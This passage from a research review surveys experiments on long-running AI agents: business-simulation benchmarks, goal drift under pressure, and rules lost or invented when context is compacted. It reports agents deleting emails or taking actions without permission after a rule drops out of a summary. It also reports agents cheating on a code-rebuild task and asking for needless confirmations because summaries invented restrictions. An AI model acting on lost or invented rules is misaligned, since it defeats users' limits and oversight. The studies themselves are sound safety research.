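In these experiments, a model's average result differs greatly from its best. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one CEO-Bench run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two.

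Three of the benchmarks also show how much better the results could be. In RetailBench, only two of the seven models lasted all 180 days, and both ended with less than they started with. A hand-written policy, which Zhang and colleagues call an oracle, reached 131,510. The oracle could read information that agents have to infer, such as each supplier's quality, so the gap exaggerates how badly the agents performed.

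In CEO-Bench, a simple rule without an AI model ended with $15.8 million, more than any agent. The rule keeps prices fixed, concentrates advertising on a few customer groups and adjusts capacity to recent use. But Chen and colleagues found it by trying many variants in the same simulator, whereas each agent began without practice. The fairest comparison is in MerchantBench, where three people with no experience of online selling averaged ¥217,610, more than three and a half times as much as the best agent.

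### Changing the window and the harness

All five benchmarks limit what an agent can carry forward, but only a few experiments vary that limit to measure its effect. He and colleagues reran YC-Bench with windows of 20, 30, 40 and 50 turns. Three of the four models did best with 30 turns, and GPT-5.4 did best with 20. GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds more than doubled between 20 and 30 turns, then fell sharply with longer windows. In the original Vending-Bench, GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger window. In both of these small tests, giving an agent more of its own history sometimes made it worse at its job.

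In MerchantBench, Shi and colleagues compared a minimal harness with Hermes, a fuller one. Average final assets were 53% higher with Hermes, and seven of the eight models improved. But Hermes adds planning, code execution and reusable skills as well as extra memory, so the gain can't be credited to memory. Claude Opus 4.8 made 261 calls to the Hermes memory tool over three runs, yet its 11.5% improvement was the smallest of the seven. In CEO-Bench, two established coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, did worse than a minimal one, perhaps because their instructions are written for software engineering.

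The agents had access to their notes in all these comparisons, so none measures how much the notes help. Scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success in YC-Bench, according to He and colleagues. The three models that earned the most wrote many notes, but they also inspected contracts more often than most models and chose better clients. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes more often than GLM-5 (4.6 per 100 turns versus 2.7), but ended with an average of $103,000, compared with $1.21 million for GLM-5. A direct test would be to remove GLM-5's scratchpad and leave everything else the same.

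### When notes and actions disagree

Sonnet 4.6's YC-Bench runs show that an agent can write useful notes and then fail to follow or update them. On turn 7 of one run, it wrote down a correct formula for checking whether its staff could finish a contract in time, and a rule to take one contract at a time. On turn 8 it accepted four contracts without inspecting any of them. Over the run it had about seven contracts open at once, and 41% of its failures were contracts that all eight employees working together could have finished in time. It also stopped updating its notes, which still recorded a balance of $152,000 when the actual balance had fallen to −$3,000.

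He and colleagues call this a gap between reasoning and execution. But Sonnet may also have been following the standing instructions, which contradicted its own rule by telling every agent to run several contracts at once when possible. Grok 4.20 is a clearer case of the gap. It correctly wrote in its notes that money was running out, but with six days of funds left it took a contract from a client whose contracts it had never completed successfully.

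Notes can also do harm when an agent follows them. In one MerchantBench run, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. In the simulator each product has its own demand, so removing one only loses its sales. The agent kept acting on this conclusion, and its range shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the last day as day 285 and, with 83 days left, stopped filling empty places in its shop. It corrected the mistake only after the simulation continued past day 285.

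These cases are good evidence that a stored error can shape months of behaviour. They can't show how often it happens, because the researchers picked them as illustrations.

### Realism and randomness

Chen and colleagues object that an AI model playing a supplier, as in Vending-Bench, may reward promises that no real business would accept. Fan and colleagues add that a persuasive agent could talk such a supplier into selling below its minimum price, so the test would partly measure skill at manipulating another model. In Fan and colleagues' benchmark, a fixed program sets every price and decides which offers to accept, and a language model only puts those decisions into words.

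Real data makes the newer simulations more plausible, but each still leaves out a great deal. Chen and colleagues reduce a company's product to a quality score and omit fundraising and legal compliance. Zhang and colleagues describe RetailBench as a stress test rather than a forecast of a real shop's performance. This is a reasonable defence of its simplifications if the aim is to find weaknesses, but a stress test gives little help to someone deciding whether to let an agent manage a real shop, as Anthropic did with Claude.

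An agent might also score well by exploiting a quirk of the simulator. Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Business Arena*, a simulation of cross-border trade, by checking that using each mechanism as intended produces better results than neglecting or misusing it. Other benchmarks would benefit from the same check.

Fixed rules reduce the effect of luck on results but don't remove it. In E-Commerce Bench, two runs with identical actions end with the same amount of money, so differences between runs come from the agents and from the wording of suppliers' messages. But every agent in that benchmark faces the same simulated year, and every CEO-Bench run uses the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's chance events. Repeating a run under these conditions shows how much an agent's decisions vary, but not whether its strategy would work in a different market.

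### Does a higher balance show coherence?

Treating the final balance as a measure of coherence assumes that other skills, such as pricing and bargaining, don't explain most of the differences in balance. Some newer benchmarks also score individual decisions, which makes it possible to check this assumption.

In RetailBench, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were the two models that lasted 180 days. DeepSeek followed up its earlier decisions more reliably, acting again within a week on 73% of the products it had dealt with, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5. But DeepSeek ended with less than half as much money as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's prices were closer to the most profitable level, and customers returned fewer of its goods. The comparison uses only one run of each model, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their measures don't establish causes.

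MerchantBench separates operational coherence, which means continuing to run the shop, from strategic coherence, which means continuing to pursue the goal and revising plans as evidence arrives. Shi and colleagues measure operational coherence as the share of scheduled turns on which an agent did anything during its least active 30-day period. Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes had the highest balance of any agent but scored only 22%. GPT-5.6 Sol in the minimal harness scored 99% and earned about a third less than Qwen. A fixed rule scored 100% and earned less than half as much as Qwen. Steady activity may well help, since the human participants also scored 100% and earned far more than any agent, but it clearly isn't sufficient.

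E-Commerce Bench has the most direct measure of learning from experience. Suppose an agent buys the same item from the same supplier three times, for ¥100, ¥90 and ¥80. It never pays more than its best earlier price. If it pays the same three prices in reverse order, it overpays twice, though its average cost is identical. Fan and colleagues use this to define

$$\text{AnchorRatio} = \frac{\text{average overpayment in the actual order}}{\text{average overpayment with the order shuffled}}$$

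A ratio below 1 means that the agent improved on its earlier prices more than chance would predict. Only two of the 18 models scored below 1, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview (0.83) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.92). The benchmark comes from the team that makes Qwen. GPT-5.6 Sol, which earned the most, scored 1.22. Fan and colleagues can't tell whether agents forgot the old prices, failed to write them down, or had them and didn't use them. Calls to the memory store made up only 2.1% of all tool calls.

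Their results also allow a rough comparison of bargaining with learning. Across the 18 models, final assets have a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the bargaining score and 0.3 with AnchorRatio, counting lower ratios as better. With so few models, a correlation of 0.3 could easily arise by chance. Bargaining doesn't fully explain final assets either, because Claude Opus 4.7 was best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud but finished eighth. GPT-5.6 Sol lost a much larger share of its spending to fraudulent suppliers than Opus did, but made more than three times as many tool calls and ended with over five times as much money.

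A low balance is just as hard to interpret. Two GPT-5.5 runs in E-Commerce Bench went bankrupt on day 17, before the agent had received any revenue, because they had spent too much at the start. This shows poor cash management but reveals almost nothing about behaviour over a year. When Chen and colleagues shortened CEO-Bench to 50 days, none of the models they tried finished above the starting balance. Some investments may need longer than that to pay off, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty is in running the company even for a short time.

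Tracing money back to individual decisions can separate these explanations. Pan and colleagues link each gain or loss in Business Arena to the purchase, price or recovery decision that produced it, and find that agents with similar final balances can work in very different ways. Some protect their profit on each sale, while others sell quickly at lower prices. This kind of analysis could also help assign credit for delayed results, though it is far easier in a simulator that records every transaction than in a real company.

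The choice of end date also affects how the models compare. In CEO-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's best run had no customers left by day 420, and Claude Opus 4.8's best run lost all of its customers around the middle of the simulation. Both still scored well above their starting balance, because the score counts only cash on day 500. Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the final week and finished with $12.6 million, only about 12% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference between them would be much larger if the score also counted the company's ability to continue after day 500.

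## Experiments on whether goals, rules and manner hold

A closing balance can't show whether an agent lost money because it had stopped trying to make it or because it was bad at business. Other experiments therefore test whether, after a long stretch of work, an agent still keeps to a set goal (such as minimising a fund's carbon emissions), a rule (such as asking before deleting an email) or its usual manner of speaking. Each needs its own score, since an agent can pursue the right goal while breaking the rules, or change its tone without any effect on its work.

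Many of these studies use "drift" for any departure from a reference, even if an instruction or new evidence might justify it.

### Goals under pressure

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) puts agents in charge of a fictional firm's stock portfolio. The system prompt sets a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. One group of stocks suits that goal and another suits the competing goal of profit, so each purchase shows which goal the agent is pursuing. In the pressure test, which lasts 30 simulated quarters, the agent receives news articles and emails from stakeholders that contain arguments for the competing goal but no instruction to adopt it. In the switching test, the prompt tells the agent to pursue the competing goal for a while and then return to the main one, but the agent has to notice for itself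 when to return.

Drift through action compares each test run with a baseline run that has no pressure. If $\phi$ is the share of the available money that the agent invests in stocks suited to its assigned goal, then

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{test}})$$

An agent that invests 80% of its money correctly in the baseline and 60% in the test scores 0.2. Drift through inaction applies only after a switch. It uses $\psi$, the share of the final portfolio that is still in stocks suited to the temporary goal:

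$$GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_{\text{test}} - \psi_{\text{baseline}})$$

Both scores turn negative values into zero before averaging over 20 runs, so random variation alone gives a small positive average.

All four models were from 2024. When the prompt stated a profit goal, drift through action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Some of this may have been reasonable, since a human fund manager might also reconsider after complaints from stakeholders. Drift under pressure almost disappeared when a stricter prompt described profit as the agent's "one and only goal" and included an instruction to ignore emissions.

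Switching was harder, even with the strict prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in any of its 240 runs. But in the hardest version, with 64 quarters of the temporary goal followed by outside pressure, it scored 0.72 for drift through inaction because it kept most of its old stocks.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with equally long filler text. Most agents drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main cause. When they emptied the context window but kept the portfolio, drift no longer grew with the length of the temporary phase. It did grow when they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, which suggests that agents imitate whatever their record contains. They conclude that this imitation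 is the main cause, though they call the nonsense test only suggestive. If they are right, starting each session with an empty window should help prevent drift, unless memory files reintroduce the old pattern.

### Drift inherited from a transcript

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with models from 2025 and changed the score. The earlier score for action is cumulative, so an agent that gets the first 10 of 30 equal quarters wrong and the rest right still ends at about 0.33. The new score uses only the portfolio at step $t$, with $A_t$ invested in stocks that suit the assigned goal, $M_t$ in stocks that don't, and a total budget of $T_t$:

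$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{A_t - M_t}{T_t}\right)$$

A portfolio that is 70% right and 30% wrong scores 0.3, and the score returns to zero if the agent replaces the wrong stocks.

Every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at or near zero drift throughout the pressure test. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them manage the portfolio for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hadn't drifted on their own, mostly moved further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered.

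A model's own records can also mislead it. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models did much better.

"Drift" is a misleading word for this last kind of failure, because the agent carries on as before when it should switch goals. In Bratman's terms, its plan is too stable. Making an agent stick more firmly to its past behaviour could help it resist pressure but also make it harder for it to switch goals.

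Inherited drift matters whenever an operator replaces an agent's model but keeps its records, or lets a cheap model handle routine sessions before a better one takes over. An operator who tested Qwen3-235B only from a clean start would have found almost no drift.

It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. The models in this experiment inherited one complete transcript, whereas most persistent agents inherit notes or summaries, and Choi and colleagues found that summarising a history weakened the habits it passed on. Drift also depends on the task. In a second simulation, agents had to rank emergency-room patients with insured patients first, and drift was the share of all possible patient pairs that were in the wrong order. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini in the pressure test, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably.

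### Rules lost from summaries

The harness usually supplies the goal in the system prompt at every turn. A rule that the user mentions once in conversation is easier to lose, because compaction may leave it out of the summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a rule a side constraint. It governs how the agent does a task, stays in force until the user withdraws it or its scope ends, and could be removed without changing the task.

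In the first experiment, a user asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, the user sent a message such as "continue" to resume the task, and the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions.

The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the message to continue came only after compaction. The constraint was missing from 75 of the summaries, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those sessions (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept it. Repeating the constraint in the next message, with the same summary and mailbox, reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some summaries probably contained other errors, because at least one gave the task as deleting emails instead of suggesting which to delete.

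*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) makes the cleaner comparison by giving agents the same forbidden request with and without compaction. Each session states a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and adds ordinary work before the request. Seven models never broke the rule while it was still visible, but broke it 30% of the time after one compaction. When they had been given no rule, they did the forbidden thing 47% of the time. In a check of 81 compacted sessions, agents never broke the rule in the 18 where it survived compaction, but broke it in 40% of the other 63. An agent that loses a rule therefore seems to return roughly to its default behaviour.

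Models' default behaviour matters because training already makes them refuse some requests. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules but only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. A safety test that covers only the general norms would therefore miss most of the increase.

Chen argues that the model writing the summary, not the acting agent, causes the failure. GLM-5.1 broke 7% of the rules when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. But the acting model also mattered. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate ranged from 33% for Claude to 93% for DeepSeek. When Chen relaxed the length limit from 15 words to 300, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88% and violations fell from 28% to 7%.

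Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested stronger models on realistic tasks lasting hours. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, task scores were nearly the same whether compaction occurred every 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. The agents could recover most of what the summaries left out by rereading their own files, but those files didn't contain the rules. In one task, agents had to rebuild a program and were forbidden to copy the original, use the internet or derive the code from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. These omissions don't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

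Estimates of how many rules survive one compaction vary widely:

| Rules | Summaries | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints inserted into long records (Wang and colleagues) | Several methods, mostly with open-weight models | 17% |
| Constraints from real software issues (Wang and colleagues) | Several methods, mostly with open-weight models | 28.6% at best |
| Company rules and safety norms (Chen) | Very short summaries | 22% |
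| Three rules against cheating (Salle and colleagues) | Three frontier models | About 69% |
| Users' instructions in 44 real coding sessions (Salle and colleagues) | Claude Code | 81% |

The lowest figure comes partly from artificial records. In one of the three kinds, each record combined an average of 128 separate chats, so a model might reasonably have treated an early instruction as finished. The average for real coding sessions is more relevant to current agents. In those sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build but about 36% of those about how to work or what to leave alone.

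A rule can also survive in a summary without affecting behaviour. To measure behaviour, Wang and colleagues ask a question with two possible answers, only one of which follows the rule. A model that has never seen the rule may still pick the right answer by luck, so they calculate effective retention:

$$ER = \frac{c_{\text{compacted}} - c_{\text{no rule}}}{c_{\text{rule restated}} - c_{\text{no rule}}}$$

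Here $c$ is the share of answers that follow the rule. If $c$ is 50% without the rule, 60% after compaction and 95% when the rule appears just before the question, effective retention is $10/45$, or about 22%.

The best remedy seems to be keeping rules out of the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a separate list of constraints. The list retained over 90% of the constraints, and answers followed the rule 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% after ordinary compaction. Chen's version copies the rules word for word into the context after every compaction. It prevented all violations in the main experiment and used about 47 tokens.

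### Rules that a summary adds

Summaries can also contain rules that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) compared summaries written by two small open-weight models with a record of what each agent was allowed to do. An unsupported restriction appeared in 1.2% to 2.4% of the summaries, and a false permission appeared in 0.1% to 1.3%. In one case, a colleague had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval.

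Chu tested the effect of these sentences by replaying jobs from the point of compaction. The harness restored the files and tools to their state at that point, then ran the next part of the job four times with the original summary and four times with the suspect sentence replaced by neutral text. Removing false permissions reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs. However, Chu chose this pooled comparison after seeing the data, and the fall in a later set was smaller, from 17 to 11 of 48. Removing false restrictions made no significant difference in the test Chu had planned in advance. Agents asked for unnecessary confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original sentence and in 119 without it.

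False permissions were therefore rare but sometimes led to unauthorised actions. The harness would catch them if it checked a separate record of permissions before each action, but not if it checked only a list of the user's constraints.

### Memories that affect unrelated decisions

Even accurate memories can influence unrelated decisions. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes to skim novels. An agent that remembers this may choose a "quick" check instead of a "comprehensive" one before merging a large product catalogue.

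They ran each of 105 professional tasks under three conditions: with no memories, with neutral memories about the user's personal life, and with biased memories that reveal a trait such as impatience or thrift. Each task has some settings that matter for safety, performance or compliance. The degradation rate $r$ is the share of these settings that change from their value without memory to a worse one. The measure of drift is

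$$\Delta = r_b - r_n$$

where $r_b$ is the rate with biased memories and $r_n$ the rate with neutral ones. If a task has four important settings and biased memories worsen two of them on average while neutral memories worsen 0.2, then $\Delta = 0.50 - 0.05 = 0.45$. Subtracting $r_n$ removes the effect of simply having some memories in the prompt.

In all eight models, the biased rate (0.38 to 0.83) was far above the neutral rate (0.05 to 0.12). But another model had revised each scenario over up to four attempts to produce as much drift as possible, so Dabas and colleagues describe these figures as worst cases, not estimates of how often the problem occurs. In a fairer test, they gave each task biased memories written for a different task. $\Delta$ fell from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by more than half, from 0.43 to 0.18, for GPT-5.4.

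Memory software can make the problem worse by removing context. A remark about skimming novels may be stored as a general note that the user prefers speed, so the agent can't tell that the remark was about novels. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced its biased rate only from 0.50 to 0.33. A filter removed every biased memory from these tasks, but in harder cases it kept only 61% of the relevant memories.

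The experiment compares the effects of different memories at one moment, so it measures how sensitive an agent is to its memories, not how its behaviour changes over months. Whether the agent's behaviour drifts in use depends on what it stores about its user.

### Manner in long coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, measure changes in an agent's manner of speaking during real coding work. At chosen points in a session they copy the context, ask the copy an unrelated question such as which programming language it likes best, and discard the copy. The original session continues undisturbed. A separate copy answers the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. A model acting as judge rates each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matches the usual assistant style, and the drift gap is

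$$\Delta = \text{score after filler} - \text{score after real work}$$

An answer that disclaims any preference scores 3, while one that chooses Python may score 0. The scoring standard is therefore to avoid stating preferences, though many users would be happy with either answer.

The comparison of 23 models relies on one main Claude Code session of 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the models. But every model read the same transcript, so any peculiarity of that session affected all the results. For models from other companies, the transcript was also another model's work, so the experiment partly measures the manner they inherited from it.

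Ding and colleagues later extended the study to 57 sessions from 29 donors, mainly with Claude Sonnet 5. The average gap was only 0.165, and judges from five model families disagreed about whether it was positive or negative. They agreed more on which models drifted most. In further tests with models available in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

Compaction did not reliably reset the change in manner. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, within the ±0.08 that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no real change. That range is wide, because the average gap was 0.165 and a compaction could remove nearly half of it and still count as no change. The result is therefore good evidence against a complete reset, but weaker evidence that compaction has no effect.

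The larger study also suggests why a summary is unlikely to reset the model's manner. Shuffled passages of real work, and passages from unrelated sessions, changed its manner about as much as the original session did. The model thus seems to respond to coding work in general, which a summary would still contain. The difference in manner was already present a tenth of the way through the sessions and declined slightly after that, which looks more like a change of register on entering a new setting than a gradual change.

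The practical effects seem modest. In plain chat without tools, the main session made some older models add unwanted text when the user had asked for a single command, but newer models often followed strict formats almost perfectly. A short reminder of the expected style restored the usual manner in nearly all the models. For the format problem, an unrelated exchange with a similar structure worked as well as the reminder.

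### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift tends to settle at a stable level. At each turn $t$, they compare the probabilities that a tested model assigns to possible next tokens, $q_t$, with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, $p_t$. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate:

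$$D_t = D_{\text{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)$$

In one task, a model rewrites a passage under fixed rules while a user keeps asking for a less formal style. In the other, models play customers in simulated shopping and airline conversations. $D_t$ went up and down over eight to ten turns but did not keep rising. In the customer conversations, reminders of the goal lowered $D_t$ by 6% to 12%.

To estimate where it settles, Dongre and colleagues fit a line to the change from one turn to the next:

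$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t + \text{noise}$$

If $b$ is negative, high values tend to fall and low ones to rise, and the expected change is zero at $D^* = -a/b$. For Llama 3.1 8B, $a = 29.2$ and $b = -1.43$, so $D^*$ is about 20.4. All six fitted slopes were negative, which the paper interprets as a force that pulls the model back.

The slopes are weaker evidence than they appear. If each turn's divergence were an independent random draw around a fixed average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and $b$ would be about −1. Three of the six slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.05. Random variation around a fixed average would still be a plateau, but a negative slope can also occur when divergence rises steadily. If divergence rose by one unit per turn with random variation of two units around the trend, eight turns would give a slope of about −0.5, and the formula would produce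 an equilibrium that doesn't exist. The most negative slope, −2.44, would imply instability, with each swing about 1.4 times as large as the one before.

Another difficulty is that the reference model, GPT-4.1, reads the same conversation as the tested model. If the conversation leads both astray, the divergence between them may not increase. Menon and colleagues' experiment shows that a capable model can follow a bad transcript.

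The evidence for a plateau in manner is stronger because ContextEcho tracks far longer sessions and also finds no steady rise. The evidence for a plateau in rule violations is weak, since a rule omitted from a summary stays lost unless the user or the harness restates it. In Chen's tests, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

Telling a steady decline from a plateau requires a long series of measurements. If measurement errors are independent, 50 evenly spaced checkpoints measure a trend about 16 times as precisely as eight do. If an agent got worse each session by a tenth of the normal variation between measurements, the decline would almost certainly go undetected after eight sessions, but after 50 it would total five times that variation. Each checkpoint could test copies of the agent that are then discarded, and compare them with a control, as in ContextEcho.

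The score must also be able to rise and fall, because a cumulative score hides recovery. If there are only three rules to lose, a count of lost rules must level off at three. Averages over several models can also mislead. If each summary had the same 31% chance of losing each remaining rule, only about 3% of the rules in Salle and colleagues' experiment would have survived ten summaries. About 36% survived, probably because the models differed so much. Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, so the average curve may not describe either model.

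A more direct way to look for a restoring force is to start copies of one agent from different states and see whether they converge, which is roughly what the takeover experiment does. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B both stayed near zero from a clean start. GPT-5.1 also returned there from a drifted start, as expected if it has a single stable level. Qwen3-235B remained off course after inheriting a bad transcript, as expected if it has two attractors, though ten quarters are too few to show that it would have stayed off course.

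### Adaptation or drift

The shape of a curve doesn't show whether a change was justified, because a plateau can be harmful and a steady change can be an improvement. Chu's replay method can help identify what caused the change. In the newsletter example, an evaluator could restore the agent's files from week 11, withhold the reader's letter about cancelled buses, and let the agent continue. If it kept ranking routes by average delay, the letter had probably caused the switch to a better measure. In the archive that drifted towards profiles of drivers, the evaluator could shorten the long paragraph from week 9 and see whether later issues stayed on the timetable. The evaluator would need to repeat each replay several times, because the outputs vary by chance.

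Evaluators may know what made an agent change course, such as the stakeholders' emails in the trading simulation, and still not know whether the change was justified. They therefore need to decide before the run who may change the goal and what evidence would justify a new method. Even then, the assigned goal may be a bad one. In the emergency-room simulation, an agent gets a worse drift score if it puts a critically ill uninsured patient ahead of an insured patient with a minor complaint.

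## Experiments on software and research that agents build on over time

To replay the newsletter from week 11, an evaluator would have to restore the published issues and the spreadsheet of delays as well as the agent's notes, because the next issue builds on all of them. Finished work is therefore a form of memory, most clearly in software. The code that an agent leaves at the end of a session contains its decisions, and the agent in the next session has to work with them even if nobody wrote down the reasons. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes EvoX Genesis, a system that relies on the project's repository for continuity across more than a thousand short agent sessions.

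Unlike a forgotten note, a faulty function still has an effect whenever it runs, even if the agent doesn't remember writing it. *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* (2026) adds that memory concerns what to keep and retrieve, whereas a work product also needs rules for which version is current and how a later one replaces it.

Many software projects have an instruction file that tells agents how to run the tests and where to find things. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) reports experiments with outdated lines in such files. Agents nearly always followed an outdated test command, and followed an outdated procedure in about two thirds of runs. In 130 of the 133 runs where the agent followed an outdated path, it still found the right place, mostly by searching, but finished without correcting the file, so the next agent would lose the same time. The tasks asked only for a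 code fix, and agents might correct the file more often if asked to maintain it.

### A shortcut that costs more later

Programmers check a change by running tests, small programs that compare what the code does with what it should do. Two versions can pass the same tests but leave very different amounts of work for later, and programmers call the extra work technical debt. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-CI* that a hard-coded fix and a clean, extensible one look equally good until the software has to change.

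*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which this can happen over five versions of a program. The first version searches Python files for a piece of text. The second must also search JavaScript and C++, the third must match patterns in the structure of the code, and the fourth must fix what it finds. The fifth adds support for Go, Rust and Java.

Suppose the agent writes the rules for Python directly into the search function in the first version. By the fifth change, the program might handle each language separately in five places: finding files, checking the user's rules, searching text, matching structure and making fixes. Adding three languages would then take 15 additions, and forgetting any of them would create a bug. If the agent had started with a table of languages and written every later feature to use it, the fifth change might need only three new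 entries. The table takes longer to write in the first session, when there is only one language and all the tests would pass without it.

These counts are only an illustration, but something similar happened in a real solution to the task. By the fifth version, one search function had grown to 117 lines and contained most of the program's decisions.

### Measuring the quality of accumulated code

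SlopCodeBench contains 36 problems with a total of 196 versions to write. Each version starts in a new session with only the agent's earlier code, and the agent never sees the tests. Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline in the code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overgrown functions. They use cyclomatic complexity, $CC$, which counts the independent routes through a function and so rises with every added condition. The mass of a function $f$ is

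$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines of code in } f}$$

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with $CC$ above 10. For example, a search function with a complexity of 6 and 25 lines has a mass of 30. If the rest of the program has a mass of 70 and no function exceeds the threshold, erosion is zero. If the search function grows to a complexity of 30 and 100 lines, its mass is 300. With 100 in the rest of the program, erosion is 0.75.

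The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion rose in 77% of agents' runs and 53% of the GitHub projects. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test on 14.8% of versions, and no model completed a whole problem. Telling GPT-5.5 to avoid sloppy code reduced its average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but its pass rate fell to 9.2%. Such prompts generally made agents' initial code cleaner but did not stop it from getting worse later.

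The comparison with GitHub projects is rough because most of them are much older and larger than the agents' programs. The steps also differ, since an agent's step adds a whole feature, while a step in a GitHub project is the gap between two randomly chosen changes.

A more serious problem is that erosion hardly predicts whether the next change will succeed. Its correlation was −0.018 with the next version's pass rate and 0.167 with the next version's cost. The number of lines of code predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. Erosion therefore describes how the code is organised, but poorly measures how hard the code will be to change.

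Quality measures can also give conflicting results. Chen and colleagues compared successful solutions by 20 models with the developers' own code. Fifteen models scored better than the developers on Pylint, which checks conventions such as naming and line length, but all 20 scored worse on the Maintainability Index, which takes complexity into account.

### How errors build up

A more direct measure is the number of regressions, which are tests that used to pass and now fail. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first released as *EvoClaw*, counts them as agents develop seven open-source projects. It divides each project's real history into milestones, such as a new feature, and identifies which milestones depend on others. An agent receives a milestone only after completing the ones that milestone depends on, and always builds on its own earlier code. There are 98 milestones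 in total, with 9 to 23 in each project.

Each milestone gets two scores. Recall is the share of the newly required tests that the agent makes pass. Precision compares the tests it fixes with the tests it breaks:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{fixed} + 1}{\text{fixed} + \text{broken} + 1}$$

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. When agents did each milestone separately, starting from the developers' code, they scored over 80%. When they did the milestones in sequence, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 38.03%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on the scikit-learn project fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. No agent fully completed more than 13.37% of milestones in sequence.

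A small number of regressions lowers the score sharply, because an average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. An agent that passes 16 of the 17 new tests and breaks 1% of the old ones has a recall of 94% but a precision of only 22%, so its score is 35%. A single mistake in a widely used function could break that many tests. The low scores therefore don't mean that agents failed at most of the new work. Opus 4.6 had a recall of about 55%.

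Deng and colleagues found that total recall kept rising almost linearly over a run, while precision levelled off. Agents could still add features, but they broke old ones and often left them broken. The researchers also followed individual failing tests through Opus 4.6's runs and found that failures inherited from earlier milestones made up a growing share of the problems in later ones.

They attribute the gap between the two settings to accumulated errors. But an agent working in sequence also carries a long history that the harness repeatedly compacts, and this could explain some of the gap. The history also helped, as agents in the middle of a run typically needed about 17% fewer turns per milestone than when they started from scratch.

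SWE-CI takes 100 tasks from real projects, each covering an average of 233 days of development. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a later release with 226. One agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, another changes the code, and they repeat this for up to 20 rounds. If $a_i$ is the progress towards the developers' final version after round $i$, the score is

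$$\text{EvoScore} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma^i a_i}{\sum_i \gamma^i}$$

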